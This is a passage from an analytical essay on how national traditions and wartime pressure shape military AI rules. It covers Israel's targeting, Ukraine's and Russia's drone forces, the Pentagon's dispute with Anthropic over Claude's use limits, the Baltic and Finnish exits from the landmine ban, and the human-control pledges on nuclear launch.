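China, Britain and France have not recently fought a war that put comparable pressure on their rules for AI. China has had no major war since 1979. Britain and France bombed Islamic State, and Britain struck Houthi forces in Yemen in 2024 and 2025, but in these campaigns neither country feared for its survival or had to find hundreds of new targets a day. It is therefore unknown whether the three countries' restraint would hold under such pressure.

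The fighting in Ukraine suggests that the British and French policies are likely to be easier to follow in wartime than the Chinese one, largely because they require less human control when a drone loses its link. China says that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, which jamming can make impossible. Chinese commanders would have to give up drones that fly on without a link, or reinterpret the promise. French forces could use something like the V2U without abandoning their official position, as long as a commander had set its area and time of operation. Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" can also consist of limits set beforehand.

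### Whether pressure overrode values or values allowed it

Wartime pressure may have overridden values that restrained these forces in peacetime, or those values may have allowed this conduct all along. The timing of rule changes helps to distinguish the two explanations, because wartime danger can explain a change only if the danger came first.

| State | Limit before the war | What happened to it | When |
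|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Two human-source reports to confirm Lavender's prediction | Reportedly cut to one, and sometimes ignored | At the start of the war |
| Israel | An analyst examines each target independently | Still in force, by the IDF's account; about 20 seconds, by one officer's | After 7 October 2023 |
| Russia | People keep control in a form the state chooses | No known change | — |
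| United States | Human judgment over autonomous weapons | No change, and it did not cover Maven | — |
| United States | Specialist staff help commanders protect civilians | The Pentagon removed most of them | 2025, before the war |

Israel offers the best evidence that wartime pressure changes the rules. The army loosened several limits at once just after the deadliest attack in the country's history, then tightened some of its rules on civilian deaths within weeks. This pattern fits fear as the cause. But existing values made the change easier. Under the principle of purity of arms, soldiers are expected to do everything in their power to spare uninvolved civilians. The principle sets no minimum, so an officer could spend 20 seconds reviewing a name and believe that was all he could do in wartime.

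Russia is weak evidence that pressure overrode values, because there is no sign that Orthodox teaching or official policy ever restrained its forces' use of drones. Ukraine shows that pressure can change weapons without obviously changing values. Its engineers automated the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight but still wanted people to make the final decision, and the two aims were compatible.

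The United States fits neither reading well. Hegseth had cut the civilian-protection staff the year before, when nobody was attacking the country and senior officers were asking to keep them. Michigan Public (2026) reported that he criticised "stupid rules of engagement" shortly after the war began, but he had held that view since long before the war. The loosening came from the government of the day. More staff might not have found the 2019 note, but mapping where civilians lived was part of their job.

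If the Minab strike was an accident, American values are better judged by how the government responded to it. By late November, nine months after the strike, the government had not published its findings, accepted responsibility or announced a change to its targeting rules. Its critics in the Senate appealed to a "legal and moral obligation" to protect civilians, so that part of the American tradition still had supporters, but they could not make the Pentagon answer.

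The most explicit refusal connected with these wars came from Anthropic, a company that would not let the US military use its model for fully autonomous weapons. Klare reported in May that the military had barred Anthropic from providing services as a result. Anthropic lost a valuable customer over a stated principle, and no government in these three wars clearly gave up anything valuable for one. But the Pentagon recruited OpenAI and other suppliers to replace Anthropic, so the refusal may not have denied American forces anything.

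## Pressures that make military doctrines alike

Russia and Ukraine give opposite accounts of what they are fighting for, yet both armies faced the same jamming and fitted similar guidance software to their drones. Convergence, the process by which different states' rules or practices become more alike, may explain much that national traditions do not. But governments can adopt similar wording, set up similar military commands or fight in similar ways, and any one of these can happen without the others.

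The clearest recent evidence of convergence is in organisation, where Ukraine, Russia and now the United States have each moved to put drones under a separate command. Official wording has converged mainly among American allies and on a few narrow points. Evidence about practice comes mostly from the front in Ukraine, where automatic target recognition is already routine, according to CSIS. Very little is known about what Chinese, British or French units would do in a similar war.

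### Rivalry between the United States and China

Chinese and American officials each justify military AI by pointing to the other country. China's 2019 defence white paper warned of "technology surprise and a growing technological generation gap". *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) found that fear of falling behind the United States helped drive Chinese work on AI weapons, and that Chinese strategists studied American strategy closely. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, warned that Chinese companies were selling drones in the Middle East and advertising them as fully autonomous. Bächle and Bareis found that both governments portray themselves as competitors in a global AI race.

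Officials who want funding have good reason to say that a rival is ahead, so such claims don't prove that rivalry caused anything. A change in the rules is better evidence. For years the United States refused to sell large armed drones to many governments, partly because of a 1987 international arrangement on missile exports. Chinese companies sold to some of those governments instead, and American companies lost business because of the limit. In July 2020 the Trump administration reinterpreted the arrangement to permit more American sales, and supporters of the change cited Chinese competition.

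Rivalry seems to spread weapons more readily than rules. Kania knew of no Chinese counterpart to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and noted that Chinese military writers discussed "intelligentized" weapons more often than autonomous ones. Each country could therefore try to match the other's drones without adopting its rules for them.

Rivalry did not prevent a ban on blinding lasers. In 1995 a Chinese state company was marketing the ZM-87, a portable laser meant to injure people's eyes. That year the Pentagon renounced such weapons and cancelled one of its own. China joined the treaty banning them in 1998. Fear of a rival should have led the United States to keep its laser, although it gave up only a modest capability because the treaty still allowed lasers that damage sensors.

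### Imitation and the new drone forces

In late 2023 Ukraine's leaders had to choose between creating a separate branch for drones and leaving them with the army, navy and air force. Honcharuk (2026), in *Winning Time*, recalls that most senior officers he knew opposed a new branch. They reasoned that each branch fights in its own domain, such as land or sea, and that drones have none. Its supporters were mostly newcomers from civilian life who were used to constant experimentation. Ukraine set up its Unmanned Systems Forces in 2024, the first branch of its kind in the world.

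Honcharuk writes that the force has about 2.5% of Ukraine's military personnel but caused roughly a third of Russian losses over the past year. He advised its first commander, so he is not neutral. His account is still useful because it describes a clash between the cultures of volunteers and career generals inside one army. Both groups were Ukrainian, so national culture could hardly have decided the matter.

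Russia followed Ukraine within two years in creating a drone branch. Its defence minister announced the branch in December 2024, and an officer declared it formally established on 12 November 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026). The branch's purposes include central command, central supply and developing tactics. It is very similar to Ukraine's, whatever Russian leaders think of Ukraine's cause.

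The United States may be next. In March 2026 Major General Steven Marks, who runs the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, told senators about Rubicon, a well-funded Russian drone unit that buys its own equipment and trains its own operators. *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (Marks, 2026) calls it "a fundamentally new command structure". That June, a Senate committee proposed a four-star command for robotic warfare (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). In July Hegseth put most of the Pentagon's drone programmes under one manager, complaining in a memo quoted by DefenseScoop that the country had been slow to field such systems while production elsewhere soared.

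On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command because, he said, "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November under which the Pentagon would send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. Congress would have to authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing powers if it doesn't. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money depends on a budget bill that may not pass.

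The three armies could have reached the same answer independently, because each had drones spread across units that bought and used them differently. Marks's testimony is the best evidence of imitation, because it shows that an American general responsible for the subject had a Russian model in mind. But he did not propose copying it, and the planned command also has an American precedent. Its "service-like authorities", which would let it do some of the work of a separate service, resemble those Congress gave Special Operations Command in the 1980s.

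Armies appear to study whoever is succeeding, including their partners' enemies. The Washington Times (2025) reports that two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in China, which is Russia's partner, credited Ukraine with fighting an information-age war while much of Russia's army remained mechanised.

Some officers resist imitating other militaries. In *“We Fight Differently” Is Not a Plan*, Andreasen (2026) argues against Americans who dismiss the lessons of Ukraine's drone war on the grounds that their own army fights differently. Such appeals to strategic culture can delay imitation. China is also a partial exception, since its April 2024 reorganisation of the armed forces created separate arms for space, cyberspace and information support, but none for drones.

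A drone command does not determine whether a person approves each target. The mission statement that Vincent quotes concerns building cheap unmanned systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy lose more money than the attacker spends. Speed could still put pressure on the rules. Honcharuk argues that a unit that updates its tactics and technology every six weeks determines how it and a unit that updates once a year will fight. An army that tried to adapt that fast would have to speed up its weapons reviews or do fewer of them.

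### Allies that have to fight together

NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021, 20 months after the Pentagon adopted its five. NATO's are lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. Both texts call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's drafters almost certainly worked from the American text.

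Governments of countries with Catholic, Protestant, Orthodox and Muslim majorities all accepted the wording of NATO's principles. Either their traditions agreed on these points or the principles were too general to conflict with any tradition. Neither possibility suggests that national teaching produced the text.

Allies also have a practical reason to adopt similar methods. A British aircraft may attack a target that an American analyst found, using data that passed through a NATO headquarters, and this is much easier if everyone's software records targets the same way. In 2025 NATO bought its operational command a version of Maven, the program American planners later relied on in Iran. British and French officers at that command can therefore use much the same decision-support system as their American colleagues. Sharing a system makes their practice more alike, but each government can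 still set its own civilian-casualty threshold.

Alliances can also accommodate different rules. The treaty banning cluster bombs lets its members fight beside states that still use them, provided that members do not use the bombs themselves or request their use when the choice of weapon is theirs alone. Britain and France can therefore follow a ban that the United States rejects and still join American-led operations, though the United States can still use cluster bombs in them.

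France has resisted shared software more than most allies. Its defence ministry reached an agreement with the French company Mistral to supply AI models that run on French-controlled infrastructure. French officials explain such choices by citing national sovereignty, a lasting political tradition that affects what France buys and who controls the software. That tradition does not determine whom a commander may attack with it.

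### Suppliers and the dispute over Anthropic's limits

Armies that buy from the same company get the same software, and sometimes the same restrictions. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of a court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

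The government ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared that its use in Pentagon systems posed a "significant supply chain risk". Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic.

Courts have split over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising it, and found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld Claude's exclusion, two to one, in a separate case under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic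 asked the full court to rehear that case, arguing that the ruling would expose companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

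The constraint in this dispute came from a company's contract. The Pentagon's position was closer to a national tradition, because "any lawful use" is the most permissive form of American legalism, in which forces may do whatever the law does not forbid. Amodei argued that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values, but he objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were not reliable enough for them. He allowed that such weapons might one day prove important for national defence. More reliable models could therefore remove much of his objection to them, as better software could for the Ukrainian drone makers who wanted a person to make the final decision.

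Defenders of the Pentagon can reasonably say that an elected government should decide how its forces fight, and that a commander cannot depend on a supplier who may object halfway through a war. The appeals court's majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in Pentagon systems was a security risk. But the argument for democratic control would be stronger if Congress had written the limits on autonomous weapons into law, because without such a law, "any lawful use" leaves most of the choice to the defence secretary.

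Limits that companies set on military use of their AI seldom last when the military can turn to other suppliers. After protests by its staff, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its Project Maven contract, and other companies took over the work. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. The Trump administration has since tried to make refusals matter less. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) explains that NSPM-11 directs officials to seek contracts that stop suppliers from disabling important systems without federal approval, to bring in new suppliers quickly, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. Suppliers that want Pentagon work will probably offer increasingly similar terms.

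American companies' terms also have little effect on China or Russia, which mostly use their own suppliers. Even a supplier that both sides in a war depend on may be unable to restrain them. The Chinese drone maker DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept flying its drones, which they got through other channels.

### The states that left the landmine ban

The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, and a ban on modern autonomous weapons could face the same pressures as the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Five states near Russia joined that treaty in peacetime and left it as they came to fear an invasion. This is close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition while most others stay the same.

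| State | Joined | Main Christian heritage | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | Catholic | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | Lutheran | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | Lutheran, with large Catholic and Orthodox minorities | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | Lutheran | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | Catholic | 20 February 2026 |
| Norway | 1998 | Lutheran | Still a member |

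The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, constrained its members. Finland destroyed about a million mines to comply, although its army had long planned to use them along the 1,340 km border with Russia. The governments that left the treaty regained a weapon their officers considered useful.

Poland, the Baltic states and Finland professed much the same values in 2026 as in 2015, even though their armies could now lawfully lay mines. The Polish and Baltic defence ministers said in March 2025 that their countries would remain committed to humanitarian law and to protecting civilians in war, and Finland promised to use mines responsibly. No government said it had become less concerned about the civilians whom forgotten mines kill.

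The Russian threat alone does not explain why Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland waited until 2025 to start withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By 2025, the five states had also watched Russian minefields slow Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, and Trump's return had made American protection less certain. A government that expected to need mines also had to leave before any fighting started, because under the treaty, if a state is at war when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends.

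Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the mine ban treaty and criticised Finland's decision to leave. It had hosted the conference that adopted the text, and its governments have long treated disarmament as part of the country's role in the world. This tradition may have outweighed the pressure to leave. But Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 km long and lies in the far north, so mines would be less useful there. Both countries are historically Lutheran, so religion does not explain the difference.

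The five exits are also fewer than five independent tests. The Polish and Baltic ministers acted together, and Finland announced its plan two weeks later. Each government found it easier to leave because its neighbours were leaving, so both imitation and fear contributed. Still, a government's stated values cannot easily explain why it gave up a limit when those values had not changed.

### Agreement that people will decide on nuclear launch

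Pressure can also lead states to adopt similar restraints. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. American officials urged China and Russia to make a similar statement. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported it.

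Four of the six states have made similarly worded promises, although their officials profess quite different ethical traditions. Russia has made no such promise, and Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

Fear of error is probably the simplest reason for this agreement. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. No government wants a software fault to start a nuclear war, whatever its country's ethical traditions. Leaders also have a selfish reason to agree, since a machine that could launch without them would take away their control over nuclear weapons.

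The promise requires little of these states, but it does rule out a system that retaliates automatically, which a state might want if it feared losing its leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union considered such a system and built a less automatic version, known as Perimeter, which reportedly left the final decision to officers in a bunker. Russia is thought to have kept it. A state that gives up full automation has to protect its leaders or its chain of command in some other way.

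The wording has partly survived a change of US administration. Trump cancelled Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, but the defence act for fiscal 2025 still states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. Governments have been more reluctant to accept outside demands. The United States, Britain and France opposed the General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, despite their own promise.

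Outsiders cannot inspect nuclear command systems, so they cannot tell how closely practice follows stated policy. The Biden–Xi statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would allow software to detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to approve or reject the recommendation.
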